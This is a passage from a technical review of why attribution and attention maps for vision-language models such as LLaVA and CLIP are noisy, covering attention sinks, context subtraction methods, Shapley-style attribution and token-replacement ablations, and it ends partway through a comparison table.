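The language model in a vision-language model can produce similar bright spots. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that some of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens received a lot of attention whatever word the model was processing. In one photo, the same irrelevant spots were bright for both "knife" and "cup". Kang and colleagues call these tokens visual attention sinks. The name comes from work on text-only models, which give a lot of attention to tokens with little meaning, such as the one that marks the start of the text.

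The visual sinks and the start token had extreme values in the same two positions of their vectors, numbers 1415 and 2533. The researchers used this to detect sinks automatically. For a vector $x$ with $D$ numbers, they calculate

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. In other words, one of the two numbers must be at least 20 times the typical size of the numbers in the vector.

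They then tested whether the sinks affect the answer. Preventing the text from attending to them hardly changed LLaVA's performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens clearly reduced it. A second test measured how much each visual token adds to a text token's vector. This depends on the attention weight and the length of the vector the visual token passes on. Suppose the word "cat" gives 10 per cent of its attention to a sink and 2 per cent to a token on the cat. If the sink passes on a vector of length 0.5 and the cat token one of length 5, their contributions are 0.05 and 0.10. An attention map would show the sink as five times as bright, although it contributes half as much. In LLaVA, the sinks did contribute much less than other visual tokens.

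Sinks are only slightly more likely to be in the background than visual tokens overall. On Pascal VOC, 90.5 per cent of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 per cent of all visual tokens. On COCO, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 per cent. Some sinks in both datasets were on objects.

Kang and colleagues also moved 60 per cent of the sinks' attention to other visual tokens, but only in attention heads that focus on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, a test for hallucinated objects, from 84.76 to 85.87 per cent. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers.

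Some of LLaVA's sinks come from the vision encoder. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found that CLIP typically produces three to five tokens per image with a norm above 100, and that these tokens also attract attention in the language model. The encoder sinks have their extreme values in different positions from the language model's own sinks. On average, an ordinary visual token received 0.15 per cent of the attention, an encoder sink 1.13 per cent and a language-model sink 1.27 per cent.

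A few sinks can make an entire attention map hard to read. Suppose each token on the cat gets about 0.31 per cent of the attention, twice as much as an ordinary token. If the software scales the map so that a language-model sink has a brightness of 1, the cat's brightness is only about 0.24. An automatic threshold might then keep the sinks and remove the cat. This may be one reason raw attention overlapped so little with objects in Li and colleagues' comparison, though they tested a Qwen model.

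### Does the answer depend on them?

Removing CLIP's high-norm tokens barely changes LLaVA's average benchmark score. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, deleted these tokens before they reached LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, and the score went from 52.7 to 52.8. Deleting the language model's visual sinks left it at 52.7, and deleting both gave 52.8. The attention that had gone to the language model's visual sinks shifted to sinks in the text.

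Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with a different LLaVA model. They moved the encoder's outliers to an extra token and did not pass that token to the language model. The attention maps became cleaner, while the average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. So high-norm tokens can make an attention map noisy without being needed for the answer.

It is less clear whether the high-norm tokens still hold information about the image when they reach the language model. Fan and colleagues think they hold very little. They averaged these tokens within each of 1,000 images and found that the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so they pointed in almost the same direction.

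Luo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by decoding the tokens. They passed visual tokens through LLaVA's language model while preventing them from exchanging information, then looked at the most likely words for each token. For 300 photos of cats and 300 of people, high-norm tokens were strongly associated with the main object, while other tokens produced far fewer relevant words.

Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still carry information specific to their images. Suppose each vector has a part of length 10 shared by every image and a part of length 1 specific to its own image, at right angles to the shared part and to the specific parts of other images. The cosine similarity between two such vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99, yet the specific parts could still be enough to distinguish a cat from a person. The two groups also disagree about attention. Fan and colleagues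 report that the language model gives the encoder's sinks little attention, while Luo and colleagues found that it gives them about seven times as much as ordinary tokens.

Benchmark averages may also hide opposing effects. Luo and colleagues tested LLaVA on 600 image-question pairs, once with only the high-norm tokens and once with only the others. With only the high-norm tokens, the model did well on questions about the overall content of simple images. Leaving those tokens out improved its answers to questions about details in complex images. High-norm tokens can also be informative but unnecessary if the ordinary tokens hold the same information.

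Fan and colleagues found another group of tokens, which they call dead tokens, that may matter more for gaps. These made up about 30 per cent of LLaVA's visual tokens, were very similar across images and received little attention. Removing them raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. If dead tokens fall on an object, their scores for the object's name will hardly reflect what is there. Their effect on a map therefore depends on how many fall on objects instead of background.

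### When patches attend to the same places

Most evidence for excessive mixing across the whole image comes from attempts to use CLIP for segmentation. Labelling each patch with the class name whose vector is closest gives poor results. *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023) reports an average mean IoU of 14.1 over eight benchmarks. In one photo, CLIP correctly picked "flamingo" and "water" from ten options, but swapped the two when labelling the patches.

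Wang and colleagues blame the encoder's last attention layer. Patches in very different places attend to nearly the same parts of the image there, so they take in nearly the same content. The layer calculates its attention weights as

$$\text{Attn} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_qW_k^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector of one token, and $d$ is the length of that vector. The matrix $W_q$ turns each token into a query and $W_k$ turns each token into a key, and a token attends most to the tokens whose keys match its query. *SCLIP* replaces this with

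$$\text{Attn} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_qW_q^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) + \text{softmax}\left(\frac{XW_kW_k^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The new formula compares queries with queries and keys with keys, so each token attends most to tokens that resemble it. It uses CLIP's existing matrices and needs no training.

Suppose patches showing an ear, a belly and a piece of wall score 8, 6 and 1 for "cat" before the last layer mixes them. If all three use the same weights, say 0.2 for the ear, 0.2 for the belly and 0.6 for the wall, each ends up with 3.4 and the cat disappears from the map. If the ear and belly instead attend mostly to themselves and each other, with weights (in the same order) of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the ear and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the belly, they score 6.5 and 6.3. If the wall attends mostly to itself, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it scores 2.2. The cat's scores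 are then closer together than before the mixing and still well above the wall's.

*SCLIP* raised the average score from 14.1 to 38.2. Wang and colleagues also tried limiting how far each patch could attend in the last layer. In MaskCLIP, an earlier method, each patch attends only to itself. The table gives the mean IoU on two of the benchmarks.

| What a patch attends to in the last layer | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
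|---|---|---|
| Whole image (original CLIP) | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| Window 7 patches wide | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| Window 5 patches wide | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| Window 3 patches wide | 42.9 | 16.0 |
| Only itself (MaskCLIP) | 43.4 | 16.7 |
| Similar patches (*SCLIP*) | 59.1 | 22.4 |

Each reduction in context improved the scores, which supports the idea that CLIP's last layer mixes too much context into each patch. But *SCLIP* did best even though its patches can still attend to the entire image. Wang and colleagues note that when patches attend only to themselves, they can focus too much on simple visual features, which also makes the results noisy.

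The change in attention may account for only about half of *SCLIP*'s gain. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several attention formulas within the same software. The average score was 26.7 with the original formula and 38.7 when queries were compared with queries, a gain of 12 points instead of 24. The starting score is probably higher because the method behind that software also removes the last layer's skip connection and feed-forward network. The paper's own method runs CLIP once, checks which patches get similar class predictions and uses this to adjust the attention. It raised *SCLIP*'s average from 38.2 to 40.6.

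The fault also seems to be largely confined to the last layer. *ResCLIP* (Yang, Deng et al., 2024) found that in earlier layers, a patch on a cat does attend to other parts of the cat. Mixing the average attention from some of these layers into the last one raised *SCLIP*'s score on a version of Pascal VOC without a background class from 80.4 to 84.6. The segmentation results can therefore explain less about LLaVA-1.5, which takes its visual tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer and skips the last.

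### Which maps does this explain?

Too much context is a good explanation for noisy attention maps. Sinks are bright in these maps regardless of the word, and moving the encoder's outliers off the image makes the maps cleaner. The explanation also works well for maps that compare CLIP's final patch vectors with text, where changing a single layer more than doubled the segmentation score.

The evidence is weaker for logit-lens maps. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that high-norm tokens could cause stray peaks, since background tokens that decode to "cat" would be bright in the map for "cat". Neo and colleagues found background tokens that decode to number words in a photo of apples, which may be another example. A vector's length shouldn't cause a peak by itself, because language models like LLaVA's rescale each vector before multiplying it by the vocabulary matrix.

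But a few stray peaks can't explain why the plain logit readout on LLaVA-1.5-7B averages an IoU of only about 0.23. If a map covered all 96 tokens of a bus and also lit up five sinks in the background, its IoU would still be 0.95. Most of the shortfall must come from something else, such as gaps on the object or many more bright background cells than there are sinks. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' LLaVA experiment with logit-lens maps would test whether the outliers cause the stray peaks. If the peaks disappeared when the outliers moved to the extra token, the outliers had caused them.

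This explanation is compatible with the one based on small receptive fields, because the two can apply to different tokens in the same photo. Most tokens on a bus might mainly represent their own wheel or window and leave gaps, while a few background tokens summarise the scene and cause stray peaks. In that case, registers could remove only the peaks, and giving every token more context could fill only the gaps. The *SCLIP* results also suggest that the amount of context matters less than its source. Information about the rest of the bus would help a wheel token, but the same amount of information about the road might make its score for "bus" worse.

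## How much of the noise comes from the text?

Some of the misplaced brightness in a map matches the maps for other words in the sentence. In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B wrote a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork. The logit-lens map for "fork" lit up many of the same areas as the map for "plate". In one caption, the maps for "with" and for the full stop were brighter than those for the objects.

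Li and colleagues call this interference from context. They argue that earlier words add redundant activations to the maps of later ones because the model generates each word from everything before it. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that the vector that produces a new word inherits activations from the preceding words. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* repeats this explanation.

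### Why the maps overlap

The explanation doesn't apply to the logit lens, because its map depends only on the visual tokens and the target word's row of the vocabulary matrix, and the text after the image changes neither. If the model had written "a fork on a table" without mentioning the plate, the plain map for "fork" would have been identical. The earlier words do affect whether the model writes "fork".

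The overlap must therefore come from the vocabulary matrix or from the visual tokens. "Fork" and "plate" appear in similar sentences, so their rows in the matrix probably point in partly the same direction. The row for "fork" can be split into a multiple of the row for "plate" and a remainder:

$$w_{fork} = c\,w_{plate} + w_{rest}, \qquad a_i(\text{fork}) = c\,a_i(\text{plate}) + w_{rest}\cdot z_i$$

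If $c$ is 0.5, a visual token that scores 14 for "plate" starts with 7 points for "fork". The remainder may add to this or cancel it. Alternatively, the encoder may have mixed information about the fork into the tokens on the plate next to it.

Li and colleagues tested whether related words have similar maps. The correlation between textual relatedness and the distance between maps was −0.16 for random pairs of words and −0.359 for the most closely related pairs. In the closely related pairs, relatedness accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in distance. Even that figure may overstate the interference, because related words often name things that are in the same place.

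They also ran a placebo test, replacing the target word's map with the map of a random earlier word. Obj-IoU fell to 6.2, less than a quarter of its usual value. This shows that the maps differ from word to word, but it doesn't show that earlier words caused the misplaced brightness.

### Subtracting the earlier words

Whatever causes the overlap, a method can still try to remove it. Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map does this in five steps:

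1. Make a logit-lens map for every word piece in the prompt and in the answer so far, and set negative scores to zero.
2. Apply the logit lens to the text positions as well, to score how strongly each earlier word piece points towards the target word. Negative scores again become zero, and so does the score of any earlier copy of the target word.
3. Average the earlier maps, using these relevance scores as weights.
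4. Find the scale factor that brings this context map as close as possible to the target word's map.
5. Subtract the scaled context map and keep only the positive part.

With $A_k$ for the map of earlier word $k$, $r_k$ for its relevance and $A$ for the target word's map, the calculation is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_j A_j E_j}{\sum_j E_j^2}, \qquad \bar{A} = \max(0,\; A - sE)$$

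where $j$ runs over the cells and the formula for $s$ is the least-squares solution. The full method also applies the rank Gaussian filter to the result of the subtraction, before it sets negative scores to zero.

Suppose "plate" is the only relevant earlier word:

| Place | Map for "fork" | Map for "plate" | "Fork" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Plate | 6 | 14 | 0 |
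| Table | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scale factor is (8 × 2 + 6 × 14 + 1 × 0) / (2² + 14² + 0²) = 100/200, or 0.5. On the plate, the method subtracts 7 from 6 and sets the negative result to zero. The fork's score drops by only one point, from 8 to 7.

On Qwen2-VL-2B, subtraction without the filter cut the share of cells that wrongly lit up for words like "the" from 48 to 31 per cent (Func-IoU rose from 51.93 to 69.03). The maps for words like "fork" matched their objects only slightly better (Obj-IoU rose from 21.23 to 22.41).

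Subtraction also makes maps fainter, which could distort Func-IoU because its threshold comes from the nouns in the same image. Li and colleagues therefore include the unsubtracted map of the first prompt token in the evaluation. If a method dims the other maps too much, this map stays above the threshold and lowers the score.

### Comparing lists of predicted words

Liang and colleagues keep the subtraction and the least-squares fit but choose the weights differently. They argue that a close relationship can fail to show up in raw scores. When a model generates "traffic", for instance, "light" may have a low score and still rank among the most likely words. So they compare the 50 most likely words at the step that produced the target with the 50 most likely at each earlier step.

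The comparison uses rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, devised for incomplete ranked lists such as search results. The definition in Corsi and Urbano's *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) is equivalent to

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{X_d}{d}$$

Here $X_d$ is the number of words that appear in the top $d$ places of both lists, and $p$ controls how quickly the weights fall. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Liang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.8, so the first ten depths carry 89 per cent of the weight.

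Suppose the caption contains "a knife and a fork". At the step that produces "fork", the most likely words are "fork", "knife" and "spoon". At the step that produces "knife", they are "knife", "fork" and "bowl". The two lists share only "knife" and "fork".

| Depth | Words in common | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
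| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.128 | 0.085 |
| 4 to 50 | 2 | 0.50 falling to 0.04 | 0.102 and falling | 0.159 |

The overlap $r$ is about 0.40. Liang and colleagues weight each earlier map by $1-r$, so "knife" gets a weight of 0.60, and a word whose list has no overlap with the list for "fork" gets 1. Li and colleagues do the opposite and give the most weight to related words. Liang and colleagues regard related words as legitimate context and unrelated words as the source of the noise.

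The two papers' results on Qwen2-VL-2B, all with the rank Gaussian filter, show how much the weights matter:

| Weight of earlier words | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 24.82 | 43.34 |
| Equal for all words | 27.84 | 49.85 |
| Attention weights | 27.11 | 54.61 |
| Higher for related words (Li and colleagues) | 27.37 | 68.44 |
| Higher for unrelated words (Liang and colleagues) | 27.07 | 91.43 |

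For object words, the kind of subtraction hardly matters. All four score within 0.8 points of each other, and equal weights do best. For function words, Liang and colleagues' version scores far higher than the others, but the ranking may not be the reason. Most pairs of steps in a caption probably share few of their most likely words. The weights would then all be close to 1, and the result should be similar to that of equal weights, which scored only 49.85.

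The 2025 version's formulas differ from Li and colleagues' in two other ways that might explain the gain. They add a base map, made from the vocabulary entry with the lowest total score over the image, and they keep negative scores until after the subtraction. The ablation compares only complete variants, so it can't separate these effects.

### When subtraction erases real evidence

Subtraction can also remove evidence that belongs to the target word. Liang and colleagues measured this on 479 object tokens by adding up the scores inside and outside each object. Their method removed 82.97 per cent of the total outside the object, but also 57.72 per cent of the total inside. The subtraction is still selective, because at these rates a map with half of its total on the object would end up with about 71 per cent there.

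Subtraction can create gaps in a map when it lowers some scores more than others. If it lowered them evenly, it would do little harm, because the threshold for the map would fall too. Suppose the caption is "a red bus", and the map for "bus" scores 8 on the red panels and 6 on the windows. The map for "red" scores 10 on the panels and 0 elsewhere. If "red" is the only word in the context map, the scale factor is 0.8, and subtraction reduces the panels to 0 while leaving the windows at 6, so the map for "bus" now has a hole where the panels are.

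The least-squares fit makes this worse. Suppose the target's map consists of real evidence $T$ plus interference $bE$. The fitted factor is then

$$s = b + \frac{\sum_j T_j E_j}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

If no scores are negative, $s$ is too large whenever the real evidence overlaps the context map. In the bus example there is no interference, so the entire factor of 0.8 is an error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the context map may contain useful evidence when two words share part of the image.

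Li and colleagues' rule against subtracting a word from itself covers only exact repeats. If a caption mentions a "bus" and later calls it a "vehicle", the method can subtract one word's map from the other's. Their COCO benchmark also leaves out the common case of a prompt that names an object, because its prompt only asks for a one-sentence caption. If a user asked "What colour is the bus?", the map for "bus" would be part of the context for the answer "red".

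One word may depend on the evidence for another, even when their meanings differ. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token, then adds up the contributions along every chain of tokens. In one example, evidence from an officer's cap reached the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct contributions alone ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest chain raised it to 51st, and adding up all the chains raised it to 2nd.

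If the aim is to show what the answer depended on, subtracting the map for "wearing" could therefore remove some of the most important evidence, the cap. This is only one example, and Yuan and colleagues trace contributions through attention rather than with the logit lens, but it shows that overlap with an earlier word isn't necessarily noise.

### Overlapping queries in CLIP

CLIP doesn't generate a sentence, so earlier words can't interfere with its maps, but the maps can still highlight the wrong object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) show several methods highlighting regions for "sheep" in a photo of a horse and a dog. They blame the overlap between text vectors. Among all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, the average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10, so no pair was completely independent.

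For text vectors of length 1, their argument uses the same algebra as "fork" and "plate". If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", and the attribution method is linear in the text vector, then

$$V_{sheep} = \cos\theta\; V_{dog} + V_{rest}$$

With a cosine of 0.59, a patch that scores 10 for "dog" starts with 5.9 for "sheep". Bilgiç and colleagues call this a ghost signal. It may not appear in the final map, because the rest of the patch's "sheep" score can be negative and cancel it. This may be why text similarity correlates only weakly with the strength of the false maps (0.18 to 0.35 across the five methods they tested).

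Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, changes the query before the attribution method makes a map. In the main version, a language model lists 40 concepts for each target, including things that look similar, things that often appear in the same scene, and broader and narrower categories. The projection finds the concept whose vector best matches the query, removes the part of the query that points in that vector's direction, and repeats this with further concepts. It leaves out concepts that are too similar to the target, since removing them could also remove the target from the query. Synonyms that this filter missed lowered the mean IoU by 1.33 points on average.

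Bilgiç and colleagues tested the projection on ImageNet images with object masks, using nine combinations of model and attribution method. When the query named an object in the image, the average mean IoU rose from 48.20 to 51.61. When it named something absent, the score should have fallen, but it stayed almost the same (40.12 before and 40.27 after). Using a simpler list of ImageNet class names lowered the score for absent objects by about one point. The projection made it easier to tell maps for correct queries from maps for incorrect ones, but mostly by improving the maps for correct queries.

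The same projection could be tried on the vocabulary matrix of a generative model. The amount to subtract would then depend only on the words, whereas least squares fits it to each photo. If the rows for "red" and "bus" have little in common, the red panels would mostly remain after the subtraction, even though the two words' maps coincide there. Projection would not remove overlap caused by information mixed into the visual tokens.

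### Separating text noise from receptive fields

All the words in a caption use the same visual tokens, so any difference between the maps for "the" and "bus" comes from the vocabulary matrix. The receptive field therefore can't explain why one map is noisier than the other, but it could contribute to patterns that appear in every word's map, because those may come from the visual tokens.

Subtraction mainly reduces noise on function words. On Qwen2-VL-2B, Liang and colleagues' version raised Func-IoU by 48 points out of a possible 57, but Obj-IoU by only 2 out of a possible 75. Li and colleagues' formula can't raise any cell's score, so it can make a gap less visible only by dimming the cells around it. The gaps that the 2025 receptive-field explanation was meant to account for are therefore largely a separate problem from noise caused by the text.

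The cause of a stray peak is harder to identify. The map for "fork" may light up the plate because the two words have similar rows, or because the plate's tokens contain information about the fork. Removing the fork from the photo would help to distinguish these causes. If the plate stayed bright in the map for "fork", information about the fork couldn't be the reason, however large the receptive field. If it went dark, the plate's tokens had probably contained information from the neighbouring patches.

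## What is lost when patches are scored one at a time?

A score for a single patch can mislead when the model uses several patches together. The model might recognise a bus from either its front or its side alone, or only from both together. Many attribution methods handle at least one of these cases badly, which can leave gaps in a map even when the method works as designed.

### Two patches, two ways of sharing the work

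Suppose an image has only two patches, A and B, and $v(S)$ is the model's score for "bus" given only the patches in $S$. The patches are redundant if either alone gives a high score, and complementary if a high score requires both.

| Visible patches | Score if redundant | Score if complementary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The leave-one-out method removes a patch from the full image and records the drop in the model's score. For A this is $v(AB) - v(B)$. In the redundant case the drop is 1 − 1 = 0, and B also gets 0, so the map is blank although the two patches account for the whole score. In the complementary case each patch gets 1 − 0 = 1, so the attributions add up to 2, although the patches together raised the model's score by only 1.

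The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a patch's contribution over every order in which the patches could appear. With two patches,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

This gives A ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 in the redundant case and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 in the complementary case. B gets the same, so the two scores now add up to the correct total. But the maps for the two cases are identical, so they don't show whether the patches can replace each other or depend on each other.

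Gradient methods differ in the same way. If $x$ and $y$ measure how visible the two patches are, then $x + y - xy$ is a smooth version of the redundant case and $xy$ is a smooth version of the complementary case. The raw gradient at the full image is 0 for both patches in the redundant case and 1 for both in the complementary case, which matches leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gives each patch 0.5 in both cases, which matches the Shapley value.

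The logit lens reads each visual token separately, so two redundant tokens can both score high for "bus". It fails instead on complementary tokens. If neither token's vector points towards "bus" and the model combines them only at the position where it generates the word, the map has a gap at both.

### Replacing an object's tokens

Real objects cover many tokens, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested the effect of replacing all of an object's tokens at once. Following Neo and colleagues, they replaced chosen visual tokens with an average visual vector just before the language model, then asked the model to list the objects in the photo from COCO's categories. They counted an answer as correct if it included the object's name. The test set had 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO photos. The researchers had also erased each object with an image-editing model and dropped cases in which a model still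 reported it.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The token shares in the first column are for LLaVA-1.5.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10 | 65.30 | 83.30 |
| Object's interior (3%) | 55.29 | 65.48 | 81.85 |
| Whole object (8%) | 19.44 | 31.41 | 33.19 |
| Object and one ring around it (14%) | 11.25 | 15.12 | 23.71 |
| Top 8% by Integrated Gradients | 43.95 | 49.24 | 74.69 |
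| Top 48% by Integrated Gradients | 32.25 | 28.65 | 59.52 |
| Random 8% | 56.58 | 63.89 | 83.10 |
| High-norm tokens (1%) | 59.48 | 64.95 | 83.41 |

In InternVL, the object took up about 13 per cent of the tokens from the shrunken copy of the photo and 10 per cent of those from the tiles. InternVL named the object far more often when the researchers replaced 48 per cent of its tokens, chosen by Integrated Gradients, than when they replaced only the object's tokens. The pattern also held on Pascal VOC, where replacing the object's tokens reduced LLaVA-7B's accuracy from 73.41 to 31.37 per cent, while replacing the same number of high-gradient tokens reduced it only to 57.23 per cent.

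Redundancy could explain why the gradient ranking does so much worse than the object's outline. An object in this test covers about 46 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. If any one of them were enough for the model to name the object, each would get a Shapley value of 1/46, or about 0.02. A background token with a contribution of 0.03 would then outrank all 46, and a list of the highest-scoring tokens could miss the object almost entirely. But the gradient method also ranks tokens by the size of their scores and ignores the sign, so it may pick tokens that counted against the object.

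The interior row could be further evidence of redundancy, but it has another possible explanation. Replacing about 17 interior tokens lowered LLaVA-7B's score by 2.8 points, and replacing the outer band as well lowered it by another 35.9. The interior may be dispensable because the outer band contains the same information, or the outer band may contain nearly all the evidence, in which case the interior couldn't substitute for it. Replacing only the outer band would distinguish these explanations, but Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't report that test.

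Many objects may also have no interior to replace. The smallest objects in the test cover 0.4 per cent of the image, or about two cells of LLaVA's grid, and an object only one or two cells wide has nothing left once its outer band is removed. A bag covering 3 by 3 cells has one interior cell, while a bus covering 12 by 8 has 60, so a few large objects could supply most of the interior tokens, and the "interior" test would have replaced few or no tokens in the rest.

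When the researchers randomly rearranged the tokens within the object, classification hardly changed in any of the three models (58.44 per cent in LLaVA-7B and 83.15 in InternVL). Which cell holds which token therefore matters little for naming an object, and we may learn little about how the model reached the name from the exact position of a gap inside the object. Position matters more for drawing a box around the object. InternVL's score on that task fell from 72.64 to 37.70, although LLaVA-7B's stayed the same.

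The high-norm row fits the earlier finding that LLaVA's average benchmark score doesn't depend on these tokens. But the test removes the high-norm tokens as a group and keeps all the others, so it can't rule out that the removed tokens duplicate information in ordinary ones.

### A real case of two players

InternVL represents an object twice, once in the shrunken copy and once in the tiles, so it is a real case of the two-patch example. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens in only the shrunken copy, classification fell by 9.5 points. It fell by 6.6 points when they replaced them in only the tiles, and by 50.1 points when they replaced them in both.

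The two leave-one-out scores add up to 16.1, less than a third of the joint effect. The Shapley values are 26.5 for the shrunken copy and 23.6 for the tiles, which add up to the joint effect of 50.1. The researchers say the two sets show "strong synergy rather than redundancy", but these numbers fit redundancy better. If the model had needed both sets, removing one would have done as much damage as removing both.

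Their description does fit small objects when the task is to draw a box. Accuracy on these fell by 64.8 per cent without the shrunken copy's tokens and by 54.3 per cent without the tiles' tokens. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent, so in some cases the model must have needed both sets. For large objects, accuracy fell by 26.1 per cent without the shrunken copy's tokens and could rise without the tiles' tokens. The same model can therefore use its tokens interchangeably for one object and need them together for another. However, the group of small objects is probably tiny, because it includes only boxes under 1,024 pixels in area, and the 0.4 per cent minimum already excludes anything under 1,229 pixels in a standard 640-by-480 photo.

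Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, ran similar ablations on 614 photos of pairs of household objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B drew an accurate box around the target object 84.53 per cent of the time, and 84.58 per cent of the time when the object's interior was replaced. The interior made up more than half of the object's tokens, so a shortage of interior tokens can't explain the result. But drawing a box requires only the object's edges, so the result is only weak evidence about how the model names objects.

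Replacing the whole target cut the box score to 19.60, but Qwen still correctly answered 94.79 per cent of questions about where the target was relative to the other object, down from 96.11. Replacing a ring of surrounding tokens as well lowered this to 89.74. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rough layout is enough for these questions. The surrounding tokens may also contain a copy of the target's information and so be partly redundant with it. The LLaVA-7B results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because the model scored 24.82 per cent on four-option questions, no better than guessing.

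### Scoring whole objects

If patches share the work, a method can score groups of them. PixelSHAP, which Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, introduced, uses the objects in the photo as groups:

1. One model detects the objects and another, SAM, draws their outlines.
2. PixelSHAP hides some of the objects and asks the vision-language model the same question again.
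3. A text encoder turns the old and new answers into vectors, and their cosine similarity becomes the score for that combination of visible objects.
4. After many combinations, PixelSHAP estimates each object's Shapley value and colours the whole object accordingly.

When researchers replace tokens, neighbouring tokens can still contain information about the hidden object. Hiding the pixels before the encoder mixes them prevents this.

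Exact Shapley values for ten objects would require testing 1,024 combinations. Goldshmidt reports needing only slightly more model runs than there are objects, which takes 15 to 74 seconds per image. The method first hides each object on its own (leave-one-out), then samples some larger combinations. The first step alone reportedly has a correlation of 92 per cent with exact Shapley values, but Goldshmidt takes that figure from an earlier method for text prompts. Leave-one-out also misses objects that can stand in for each other. If a photo shows two buses and the question is whether there is a bus, hiding either one doesn't change the answer, so both get zero until a sample hides them together.

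Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on COCO photos. For each photo, GPT-4o wrote a question and named the object needed to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 67.5 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 60.6 per cent with GPT-4o and 49.8 per cent with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Always choosing the most central object was correct in 37.5 per cent of cases, and always choosing the largest was correct in 22.7 per cent. Goldshmidt didn't compare PixelSHAP with any other attribution method.

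This tests plausibility, since GPT-4o decided which answers were right and the tested model may have relied on something else. On a measure closer to faithfulness, PixelSHAP's lead is small or absent. Hiding the object it ranked highest changed GPT-4o's answers by 27.6 per cent and LLaVA's by 21.4 per cent, while hiding the largest object changed answers by 23.7 per cent. The results give only one figure for that baseline, not one per model. Hiding a large object also removes more of the image, which favours the baseline.

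How an object is hidden also matters. A mask that follows the object's outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognise, while a rectangle also covers parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt's compromise is to mask a rectangle but leave the neighbouring objects visible. With this mask, GPT-4o's first choice was correct in 60.6 per cent of cases, compared with 57.6 per cent for the outline and 53.2 per cent for the plain rectangle.

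PixelSHAP can't explain an individual word of an answer, because it compares whole answers. It also gives no score to anything the detector missed, and it gives every pixel of an object the same score.

### Searching for the regions that matter

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, use smaller groups. Their method, EAGLE, divides the photo into 64 superpixels and ranks them for any chosen word or set of words. For a group of regions $S$ out of all the regions $V$, it calculates

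$$F(S) = p(S) + \big(1 - p(V \setminus S)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target word when the model sees only those regions and the earlier text stays fixed. The first term asks whether the group is sufficient, and the second whether the rest of the photo fails without it. EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises $F$ the most.

The two-patch example shows why both terms are needed. When A and B are redundant, A alone scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second. When they are complementary, A scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The total is 1 either way, while an irrelevant patch gets 0. Both terms also helped in an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using only the first worsened the deletion result from 0.460 to 0.525 (lower is better), and using only the second worsened the insertion result from 0.701 to 0.618 (higher is better).

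Ranking $n$ regions takes $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations of $F$, or 2,080 for 64 regions, and each evaluation uses two images. The next table compares EAGLE with Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map on single words from COCO captions. Insertion and deletion are the word's average probability as regions are added or removed, and "peak on object" is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the object's mask.

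| Model | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Peak on object (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Token Activation Map | 0.386 | 0.416 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
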